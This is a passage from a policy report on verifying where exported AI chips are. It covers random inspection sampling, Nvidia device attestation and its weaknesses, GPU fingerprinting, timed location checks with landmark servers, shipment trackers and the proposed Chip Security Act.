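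An inspector who finds no missing chips in 59 checks can be fairly confident that fewer than 500 are missing, but could easily have overlooked a smaller loss. If 50 were missing, 59 checks would have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding any of them.

The draw must also be random, and the owner must not be able to change the list afterwards. With a Merkle log, the inspector can store a witnessed checkpoint before drawing the serial numbers, so an owner who learns that chip 4,117 was drawn cannot remove it from the log undetected. It also helps to spread the checks over many servers. If the 500 chips left in about 63 whole servers, the inspector learns hardly more from reading all eight chips in one server than from reading one of them.

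Finally, the calculation assumes that each check is reliable. If the owner has replaced every missing chip with a replica and the inspector recognises only half of the replicas, the share of chips that the inspector can identify as missing falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119. If the inspector recognises none of the replicas, no number of checks is enough.

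### Shavit's sampling scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same kind of arithmetic for the harder task of checking whether anyone has used a large number of chips to train an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each chip would save a record of part of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the owner's chips every month.

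The share m now has two parts: the fraction of the owner's chips that took part in the forbidden training, and the chance that such a chip saved a record during the month. One of Shavit's examples is a model that takes 314 H100s a year to train. If the owner has 100,000 chips, the fraction is 0.00314. A chip that saves a record every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the owner, the formula gives:

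```
n = ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) = 771
```

Inspectors can spread these 771 checks over the year, or about 63 a month. An owner with 1,000 chips would need only 7 checks a year, and one with 10 million would need about 77,000, because the same 314 chips are easier to hide in a larger stock. Smuggling is also harder to detect in a larger data centre. Detecting 500 missing chips takes 59 checks in a data centre of 10,000 chips, but about 600 in one of 100,000.

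Offenders can also spread their activity over several companies so that each company's share looks small. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one large owner and sampling from the whole stock. This would also help detect diversion. If 100 data centres were each missing 50 of their 10,000 chips, then 598 checks across all of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, although most of the data centres would get only about six checks.

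Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a training run of roughly this size. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. If they looked for diverted chips instead, they could make about 600 checks at each of almost 390 data centres. But the rate of 1,000 chips a year is an assumption, and it is more plausible if owners send the chips to a central place than if inspectors travel to the chips.

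Shavit's inspectors first check that the chip's serial number matches the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. They then read the saved records and look for signs of physical tampering. The scheme depends on a full list of each owner's chips, so Shavit wants governments to monitor the supply chain from the few factories that make advanced chips. Otherwise, an owner could buy chips in secret and report a smaller total.

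### Visits, cameras and returned chips

One way to check on chips is the on-site inspection that Avellar and Grunewald describe. The owner first sends in its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. Inspectors then visit, read a random sample of serial numbers, and take photographs with the time and location attached. They should also test whether the equipment works and look for signs that somebody has moved the labels, because the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared rows of replicas. Even without a list, a visit can give inspectors reason to investigate, for example if they expect tens of thousands of chips and find a building that could not power or hold them.

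In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise names physical inspection as one of only two methods that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other is timing a chip's replies over a network, which Feldgoise and colleagues found more cost-effective. Inspections are expensive and show where the chips are only on the day of the visit. With enough notice, an owner could borrow chips from another site or bring some back. Unannounced visits make this harder, but a US agency usually can't enter a foreign data centre without the cooperation of the owner or the local government.

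Cameras are cheaper. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. For data centres, the main new risk is that the owner replaces the live picture with an AI-generated one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage with a key stored in the hardware, and placing each camera in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. They also describe a system from nuclear verification that surrounds guarded items with a laser curtain, which a forger would have to defeat as well as the cameras.

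Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry one through the building while an auditor gives instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or turn into an unexpected aisle, which are difficult to fake in real time. Better video would not let either method show whether the chips work, because a camera films the outside of a server, and a real server with real stickers looks the same either way. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as moderately effective, and Feldgoise and colleagues judge that it falls short on security.

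Avellar and Grunewald want a chip registry for random return requests, spot checks in which the owner sends the chip to the inspector instead. The owner would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL. Embassy staff could then read the chip's electronic ID and run it, which is much better than looking at a sticker through a camera. The deadline of a day or two is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Meeting the deadline is not conclusive proof, because a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, but a smuggler would have to find that particular chip, remove it from a working server and get it across two borders in time.

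Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while Feldgoise and colleagues put mail-in inspections among the methods that are not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that someone could cheat by sending a replica or putting the requested serial number on a different chip. If embassy staff only compare labels, the lower rating seems fair. If they have the equipment and training to test the silicon, a return should be at least as hard to fake as a visit, but few diplomatic posts now have the equipment, the training or secure storage for the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

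They also argue that returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make when chips fail, but this is true only of very small samples. A data centre with 10,000 chips replaces about 45 a year at the rate they cite. The 59 returns needed to detect a 5 per cent loss would more than double its swaps, and the 598 needed to detect a 0.5 per cent loss would be about 13 times the normal number. BIS could lend replacement chips, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, or request a handful of chips from each of many data centres, though it would then learn little about any single one.

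## Device attestation: what a chip can say about itself

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can identify themselves without leaving the rack through device attestation, in which a chip signs a fresh challenge with a secret key held in its hardware. Once a server is set up for it, the check is easy enough to repeat every day.

Nvidia built attestation for its customers, not for export control. For example, before a hospital uploads patient records to a GPU it rents in someone else's data centre, it may want proof that the GPU is genuine and runs unmodified firmware (the low-level software built into the device).

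### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of protections Nvidia first offered on the H100. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip and keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures made with the private key but can't produce them. Nvidia's certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a GPU Nvidia made. A verifier can follow a chain of certificates from the chip to Nvidia's root certificate, much as a browser does for a website.

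Suppose that chip 001 is now in a server in Johor, and BIS runs the verifier. The check has six steps:

1. The verifier picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server as the challenge.
2. The GPU gathers "measurements", which are hashes of its firmware and of important settings, and puts them in a report together with the nonce.
3. The GPU signs the report, and the server returns it with the chip's certificates.
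4. The verifier checks that the report contains the right nonce, that the signature is valid, and that the certificates lead back to Nvidia's root.
5. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that answers this in real time.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for its firmware and drivers.

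A server that sent back yesterday's report would fail at step 4, because that report contains yesterday's nonce. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for checking a single GPU from the newer Blackwell generation.

BIS could check the report on its own computers or send it to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which runs the checks and returns a signed result. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything such a result contains. Some fields cover the nonce, the signature, the expiry and revocation of each certificate, the firmware and driver versions, and whether the measurements match. Others give the GPU's model and unique identifier, and whether its debugging features are enabled. No field gives the GPU's location, its owner or the work it is doing.

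### What a valid answer proves

If every check passes, something holding chip 001's key signed a reply after BIS sent the challenge, because nobody could have guessed the nonce beforehand. If the key has never left the chip, chip 001 itself replied, so it still existed, had power and could exchange messages with BIS. It was also running firmware that matched Nvidia's reference values.

The reply would look the same if the chip were in Shanghai. A server in Johor could forward the challenge there and pass the signed report back to BIS. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different way to identify GPUs, notes that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is. To establish a maximum distance to the chip, BIS would also have to time the reply.

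Attestation does not identify the owner either, because the key belongs to the chip and stays the same after a sale. A reseller could obtain a valid report from chip 001 the day before delivery, and its customer could obtain another the day after.

A valid report also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. If a company in Beijing takes over a hospital group's contract, as in the earlier rental example, the firmware measurements may stay the same. Confidential computing can make the use harder to discover, since one of its goals is to stop the data centre's operator from reading a customer's code and data.

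Finally, a verifier learns nothing about a chip that it never challenges. In the running example, BIS would not challenge the 100 chips that the factory left out of the log, because it would not know they existed. BIS could also receive valid replies from all 10,000 chips in the log when only 9,500 of them are still in the data centre. This could happen if whoever holds the other 500 keeps them switched on and forwards the challenges to them.

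### What attestation adds to a log entry

Even so, a signed reply ties a log entry to a chip much more firmly than a label can. The first entry for chip 001 could include the chip's public key as well as its serial number. When the data-centre company received the chip, it could send it a challenge, check the reply against that key, and attach the signed report to its confirmation of the transfer. The company would then have evidence that it had received the chip in the log, and not a weaker GPU that a reseller had relabelled with chip 001's sticker.

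A replica would also fail the challenge. The non-working servers allegedly used in the Super Micro case could not have responded at all. A more elaborate fake might return chip 001's electronic chip ID, but it could not sign a new nonce without the private key. An on-site inspector should disconnect the server from all outside networks before sending the challenge, so that a replica cannot get the signature from the real chip elsewhere. The inspector can check for revoked certificates afterwards.

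People who read the log later have a further problem, because they did not see the inspector choose the nonce. A dishonest inspector could collect a reply in March, ship the chip abroad, and enter the reply in December as if the challenge were new. The log can prevent this if the inspector has to use the root of its latest witnessed checkpoint as the nonce. Nobody could have known that root before the last entries went in, so the chip must have signed after that. The next checkpoint then covers the reply and shows that it already existed. With daily checkpoints, any reader could date the reply to within about a day. (This fails if the log's operator is in on the fraud and can choose the last entries itself, because it could then work out a root in advance.)

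Nvidia's list of public keys might also reveal omissions from the log. If the factory makes 10,100 accelerators but logs only 10,000, and Nvidia issues certificates for all 10,100, there will be 100 more certificates than logged chips. An inspector who could see both the list and the log could ask about the difference. A dishonest factory could avoid this by never requesting certificates for the 100 unlogged chips. Those chips would fail attestation, but a smuggler's customer could still train AI models on them, because Nvidia lets owners run an H100 with confidential computing switched off.

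### Why a chip may not answer

A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald point out that location checks based on attestation therefore offer little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored, which is when the Super Micro servers were allegedly reboxed and sent to China. Even a chip that is running normally may not respond, because some data centres keep sensitive systems on a network with no internet connection. Nvidia offers a way to check reports locally at such sites, but warns that local information about revoked certificates can be out of date.

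The owner may not have set up attestation. On an H100, this requires turning on confidential computing, which works only with certain host processors (the general-purpose chips that run the rest of the server). Once the owner installs a small program on each server, Nvidia's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can verify the GPUs daily or on demand and show whether each one has passed. But it offers attestation only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so it would not verify H100s. Nvidia also describes the software as opt-in, and a smuggler is unlikely to install it.

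An attestation check can fail because of a fault in the verifier. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, uses Nvidia's service to check GPUs. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a result. An outage could therefore make thousands of chips appear to have gone missing at once.

A chip may also reply but fail the check. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently disabling part of it. The repair changes the measurements, so with certain driver versions a genuine GPU fails attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* covers more ordinary causes, such as a missing certificate file, which reinstalling the software may fix.

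| What the verifier sees | Possible innocent cause | How diversion could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from one chip | Repair, storage or a network fault | Someone has sold the chip and disconnected it |
| No reply from a whole site | A power cut, or an outage at the verifier | The servers have left the building |
| A reply with unexpected measurements | A memory repair or an unusual driver version | Someone has altered the firmware |
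| A reply with a revoked certificate | The maker has withdrawn the certificate after finding a flaw | Someone is using a key that the maker knows to be stolen |

An owner can also deliberately stop a chip from reporting. In the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) acknowledge that software cannot stop an operator from cutting a GPU's power or network connection.

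The more often chips miss check-ins for ordinary reasons, the less a missed check-in should worry BIS. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 chips are under repair or switched off on an ordinary day. If 500 stolen chips also stop responding, about 700 will miss their check-ins, and BIS should notice. If only 20 are stolen, the total rises to about 220, which could easily be due to more repairs than usual. BIS would need to know how long each chip had not responded and what explanation the owner gave, so the value of attestation depends heavily on the rules for missed check-ins.

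### When someone else has the key

A valid signature identifies the chip only if nobody has copied its key. Nvidia designed the H100 and its successors to resist software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. That exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents a GPU, because the data centre has guards and the hospital trusts the operator not to take its own servers apart. A suspected smuggler, however, has physical access to the chip and may keep it in a private workshop for months.

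Physical access can expose the keys behind attestation. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from a server's Intel processor on a hobbyist's budget, then passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not extract the GPU's own key. The GPU's report was genuine, but they misrepresented which machine it came from.

The same weakness would let a server in Johor answer with a signature from Shanghai. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. These remedies are awkward for export control because BIS would be using attestation to help establish where the hardware is, so it could not assume the location was secure.

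The consequences would be worse if somebody copied a GPU's key. An ordinary computer in Johor could then answer every challenge for chip 001 while the chip worked elsewhere. Timing the replies would not reveal this, because they would come from where the chip was supposed to be. BIS could ask Nvidia to revoke the certificate, but it would see nothing suspicious in the replies.

Because each GPU has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every diverted chip, which means 500 times in the running example. At the average price in Kondi's study, a server costs roughly $33,000 per GPU. An extraction that cost a few hundred dollars per chip might therefore be worthwhile, but one that took weeks in a laboratory or often ruined the chip would not. Governments have larger budgets and might settle for fewer chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*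 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that protection against tampering may have to withstand attackers up to and including states.

Better protection would help mainly with chips that Nvidia has yet to make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that insecure AI chips may need replacing before anyone can rely on their built-in security features. The owners of several million existing accelerators are unlikely to agree to replace them just to improve a log.

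### Recognising a chip by its hardware

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU without a stored key, using the small differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip. Like the physically unclonable functions described earlier, the method compares a chip's outputs with a list made in advance, but it uses software instead of a special circuit.

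Tee and Happel's program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from one GPU to the next, and the program records it as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays in the race, so the same GPU produces a different fingerprint for each seed. Before a chip went on sale, its maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A verifier would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the fingerprint it returned with the recorded one. The verifier would use each seed only once, because the owner could save the fingerprint and send it again after moving the chip.

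Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, or 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they recorded eight runs as fingerprints and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and 100 per cent of the time from the better match of two runs (95 per cent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 per cent).

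The result is impressive for a test of this size, but it falls well short of what BIS would need. At the lower end of that interval, the method would misidentify 150 of 10,000 chips, and accuracy could fall further with so many chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel expect that more GPUs would require more fingerprints of each.

The test also had no way to reject a fingerprint, because it matched each one to whichever of the 24 GPUs it most resembled. A data centre could present a GPU that is not on the list, so the verifier would need a rule for rejecting it. Tee and Happel found that the same GPU occasionally gave quite different fingerprints, so a strict rule would sometimes reject genuine chips.

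Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, changes temperature or is moved to another country. It is also unclear whether an attacker could model a chip well enough to predict its fingerprints. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and an owner who found a way to finish sooner could use the time saved to make the chip seem closer than it is. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that an attacker who defeats one does not defeat them all.

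To check a chip every day for five years, a verifier would need fingerprints for about 1,826 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the maker would have to spend almost 12 hours recording them for each chip before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

The resulting list would have to stay secret, because anyone who obtained it could look up the answer to every future challenge. Public keys are easier to manage because Nvidia could publish all of them without helping anyone imitate a chip.

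### Who should check the answers

At present, Nvidia controls almost every part of the process. It issues the certificates through its Device Identity Services, runs the service for checking whether they have been revoked, publishes the reference values and runs the main verifier. Intel's service passes on Nvidia's result for GPUs, so it is not an independent alternative. Outside researchers have found the system hard to examine because it is proprietary and Nvidia has published few detailed specifications (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025).

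Keeping Nvidia in charge would be the quickest option, since the service already exists. The company might notice some suspicious chips without a new system. According to its privacy notice, the verifier collects each GPU's unique identity and the internet address that a request came from. If a chip sold to a company in Johor sent requests from an address in another country, Nvidia could ask why, although an owner can easily disguise the address. But Nvidia would be investigating its own customers, and outsiders might be unable to check its findings, as with its count at Megaspeed.

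A government verifier would have no sales to protect. O'Gara and colleagues favour government oversight partly because officials are less subject to commercial incentives, but they also warn that careless designs could help governments monitor people's legitimate activities. BIS could probably afford the computers, since checking 10,000 signatures takes very little computation, but it would find it harder to pay investigators to follow up on every chip that fails to respond. Foreign data centres might also object to sending a US agency daily reports on which of their servers are running.

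Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors accredited by BIS could do some of this work. No accreditation system exists yet, and an auditor that the data centre chose and paid would have a reason to be lenient.

The three options can be combined, because checking a signature requires no secret. An auditor could collect the signed reports, and BIS and the importing country's trade ministry could each check them again. For this to work, the log would have to keep each full report and its certificates (or their hashes, with the originals stored elsewhere). If it kept only the result from Nvidia's verifier, readers would have to trust that Nvidia had checked the report properly.

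Every verifier would still rely on Nvidia's root certificate. If a government forced the company to certify a key stored in an ordinary computer, that computer could pass for a GPU, and checking with a second verifier would not expose it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any system built into chips. A public Merkle log of certificates would make this fraud riskier. Nvidia would enter each chip's certificate when it made the chip, and verifiers would reject any certificate that was not in the log. To hide that chip 4,117 was missing, Nvidia would have to enter a second certificate for it, possibly years after the first. Every witness's checkpoint would cover that entry, and any reader of the log could find it.

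The power to revoke certificates needs limits as well. Whoever has it can make a working GPU fail attestation, and customers who require a valid report would then stop using that GPU. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a verification system can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. For chips in Malaysia, those parties might be BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and an auditor, with Nvidia revoking a certificate only after all three had approved.

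## Location verification: what the timing of a reply shows

A signed reply from chip 001 has the same contents whether the chip is in Johor or Shanghai, but it takes longer to arrive from Shanghai. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, can measure the delay and work out how far away the chip could be. This is one form of location verification, which means any method of checking where a chip is after export.

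### The distance bound

No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends chip 001 a fresh nonce, so that the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance, and a correct reply arrives T milliseconds later. In those T milliseconds, one signal must have travelled to the chip and another must have come back, and the chip also needed some time, p, to compute its answer. If d is the straight-line distance to the chip and c is the speed of light, then:

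```
T ≥ 2d/c + p

and therefore   d ≤ c(T − p)/2 ≤ cT/2
```

So the distance is at most the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. The calculation doesn't require p, since leaving it out only makes the limit looser. It doesn't rely on the chip's clock either, because both times come from the landmark's clock.

A reply within 5 ms puts the chip within 300 km/ms × 5 ms / 2 = 750 km of Kuala Lumpur. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 25 ms however good the connection is. It will usually take much longer, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which raises the minimum to about 37 ms, and cables rarely run in a straight line.

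| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, vacuum speed | Maximum distance, fibre speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |

The vacuum figures are safer for enforcement because they hold whatever the signal passes through. The fibre figures are based on the assumption that it travelled through fibre all the way.

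Timing can therefore reveal forwarding, which attestation alone cannot detect. If the 500 chips missing from the data centre are in Shanghai and a server in Johor forwards the challenges to them, their replies still take at least 25 ms, because forwarding a message cannot shorten its journey. Timing still does not detect the 100 unlogged chips.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

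Many things can slow a reply, such as a congested link, a detour through Tokyo or a busy server. If chip 001 is in Johor, about 300 km from the landmark, and replies after 40 ms, the formula only places it within 6,000 km of the landmark, a circle that includes both Johor and Shanghai. This measurement therefore can't confirm that the chip is still in Malaysia, but it doesn't show that the chip has left either.

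A fast reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one. Added delay cannot make a reply from Shanghai arrive in 5 ms, so a single reply that fast shows that the chip was not in Shanghai at that moment, even if the previous twenty replies were slow.

The distance limit applies to the device that computed the reply, which could be any device holding the key or a copy of it. The hardware fingerprints of Tee and Happel need no stored key, but each run takes 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel 435,000 km and back, farther than the Moon. A verifier would have to subtract the program's expected running time from the measurement, and a 10 ms error in that estimate would shift the limit by 1,500 km.

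Signing also adds to the reply time. If a GPU needed 20 ms to produce a signature, the limit could never be tighter than 3,000 km. In a distance-bounding protocol, the landmark avoids this problem by timing only the challenge and the answer. The chip commits to a random number beforehand, answers at once with a simple combination of that number and the challenge, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

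### Where to put the landmarks

The required reply time depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. From Kuala Lumpur, the nearest Chinese province is Hainan, about 1,900 km away, so a reply within 12 ms rules out Hainan and the whole mainland. A signal from Kuala Lumpur to Johor and back needs about 3 ms through fibre, which leaves a comfortable 9 ms for detours and computation.

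Location is harder to verify in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need an answer in under a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. The landmark would have to be very close to the data centre, and the chip would have to respond almost instantly. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near jurisdictions where the risk of diversion is high.

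Using several landmarks can also narrow down a chip's position. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 ms could be in Singapore, much of Sumatra or part of southern Thailand. If the same chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 1 ms, it must also be within 150 km of Singapore, which excludes Thailand. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also published Avellar and Grunewald's paper, gives the precision of such methods as roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Choosing the landmark sites is difficult, according to IAPS, and the operator would have to revise the choice as internet traffic patterns change.

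Satellite positioning is far more precise than reply timing, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But GPS signals may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS notes that someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Methods that infer a position from nearby mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi routers are more precise than timing but less precise than GPS, and people have long manipulated them too.

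For keeping chips out of China, knowing the right country or region is usually enough, but enforcing some rules now in force requires a more precise location. Since 19 November 2026, many sales across the narrow strait between Johor and Singapore have needed a licence, yet replies from the two sides may differ by only a fraction of a millisecond. Timings taken from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would probably not show that someone had moved a server across the causeway without a licence.

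IAPS concedes that technically advanced adversaries could still falsify a timed check, but expects that adding a chip registry would make large-scale falsification impractical for most non-state smugglers.

### Network delay and false alarms

Delays can only lengthen the reply time, so the landmark should send several challenges and keep the fastest reply. Suppose congestion makes one reply in ten miss the 12 ms limit. With one challenge a day, about 1,000 of the data centre's 10,000 chips would fail each day, and BIS would soon ignore the alarms. With five challenges a day, a chip fails only if all five replies are slow, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The data centre would then produce one false alarm about every ten days.

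That calculation assumes the delays are independent. If a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable and the traffic takes a longer route, all 10,000 chips can fail the timing check together, and sending more challenges will not help. The network is the likely cause when every chip at a site slows down by the same amount, but if 500 chips take 45 ms while the other 9,500 still answer in 4 ms, an investigator should find out why those 500 are slower.

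A change in a chip's usual reply time can suggest that the chip has moved, even if it still passes the location check. If chip 001 has answered in 4 ms for a year and starts answering in 7 ms, it may now be at another site in the region. IAPS suggests watching for such changes, but notes that a data centre's new internet connection could have the same effect.

A log entry for a timed check should therefore contain the landmark's signed measurement rather than an interpretation such as "Chip 001 is in Johor." It should record which chip answered, which landmark timed it, when, and how long the reply took. If a reader later learns that the landmark was faulty or that its operator had moved it, they can use the raw figures to reassess every entry that depended on it.

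### What landmarks would cost

Published cost estimates differ somewhat. IAPS estimated that a software-only solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite that study, put firmware development at under $1 million and a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figures are safer for planning because a dense network needs secure servers running day and night in many countries.

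Even $12.5 million, the top of the range, is small compared with the value of the chips. It would buy about 47 AI servers at roughly $268,000 each. If the network covered a million chips, it would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip a year.

These sums pay for sending challenges and timing the replies, but not for investigating the failures.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 through CSET, Feldgoise's research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise summarised it in the October interview with Tavenner.

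Feldgoise and colleagues sorted the available methods into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. The last category includes satellite positioning, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies, which they call ping-based location verification. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of their criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). The rest were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

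To choose between the two remaining methods, Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The number of scenarios matters less than it might seem, because each one runs a set of assumptions through a model, and ten million runs cannot correct an assumption that they all share. But the result does at least hold across the values that Feldgoise and colleagues tested. It is also unsurprising, because a landmark can challenge another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to walk to them. Timed replies seem to be the cheaper way to produce leads, though an inspector can still find things that a landmark cannot, such as a rack of undeclared chips.

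CSET recommends using timed replies for routine checks and inspections to follow up leads. It expects a modest benefit. Timed replies would flag chips that are not where they should be and make smuggling more expensive, which might deter some of it, though Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much. CSET also warns that these methods have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

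Landmarks can measure where a chip might be, but someone also needs a record of where it is supposed to be. CSET wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands several times, and to report any chip found elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each reseller had this duty for its own customers instead, one careless or dishonest reseller would be enough to lose track of chips. A transfer log would give the central body the list it needs, provided that companies entered their sales.

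CSET would also have a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD operate them, which could start sooner because they already control the firmware. But the proof that a chip is within 750 km of a landmark holds only if the operator runs the landmark honestly and reports its true location, and a manufacturer might prefer not to discover that 500 of a large customer's chips are missing.

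### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has already built part of such a system. Its opt-in monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers track the performance of their chips across several data centres and can also verify GPUs by attestation. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

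According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location verification based on communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's own servers. The feature would appear first on Blackwell chips. Others had already built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, so the method does not seem to require new hardware.

Location verification may be enough for a company that wants to know whether an employee has moved its servers. A smuggler can decline to install it, but if most honest owners used it, a seller would at least have a reason to question a refusal before the next order.

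### Before the chip is switched on

Like attestation, timing does not work while a chip is unpowered in transit or storage. A later timed check could reveal a problem if the chip never came online or its first reply came too slowly, but by then the chip might have been in another country for a month.

US authorities have used a different tool for this period. In August 2025, Reuters reported that they had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to go to China illegally. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, which carries the report, they use the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, and the trackers can help build cases against the people involved.

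According to I-Connect007, five people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in Dell and Super Micro shipments containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging, and some were about the size of a smartphone. In one case in 2024, they were inside the servers. Dell said it was unaware of any government initiative to place trackers in its shipments, Super Micro declined to discuss its security practices, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products. These responses don't contradict the report, since the authorities could have added the trackers after the goods left the companies.

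A tracker in a box shows only where the box is. If the Super Micro servers were moved into unmarked boxes, as alleged, a tracker in the original packaging might have been left behind. A tracker inside the server would be better evidence, but it would still show only where the server is, and the server may no longer contain all eight of its chips.

Trackers can follow a chip during shipping, and landmarks can check its location once it starts replying to them. Investigators need a reason to suspect a shipment before they hide a tracker in it, and putting one in every crate would make trackers much less useful because smugglers would know to look for them. Between the tracker's last signal and the chip's first reply to a landmark, the log's entry for the chip depends on what whoever has the crate reports.

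### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires location verification for AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to advance a revised version, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The legislative history in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives the same date and count.

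The committee's version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time. Because the duty arises when a chip is exported or transferred, it would apparently not apply to a chip already abroad until somebody transferred it again.

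The Act defines a mechanism broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. Newsroom America lists the main choices as facility inspections, ping-based signals and company attestations, which are statements a company vouches for, unlike a chip's signed reply. The Commerce Department would decide which to accept. The Act's value for enforcement depends heavily on that decision. For example, a statement from Company-1 in the Super Micro case would have been worth very little.

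The Commerce Department would also have to write a reporting rule within a year. Companies would tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after having a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also report any evidence of tampering. This wording suits timed replies well, because a slow reply does not prove diversion but fails to rule it out. Under this rule, the company would have to find out why the reply was slow.

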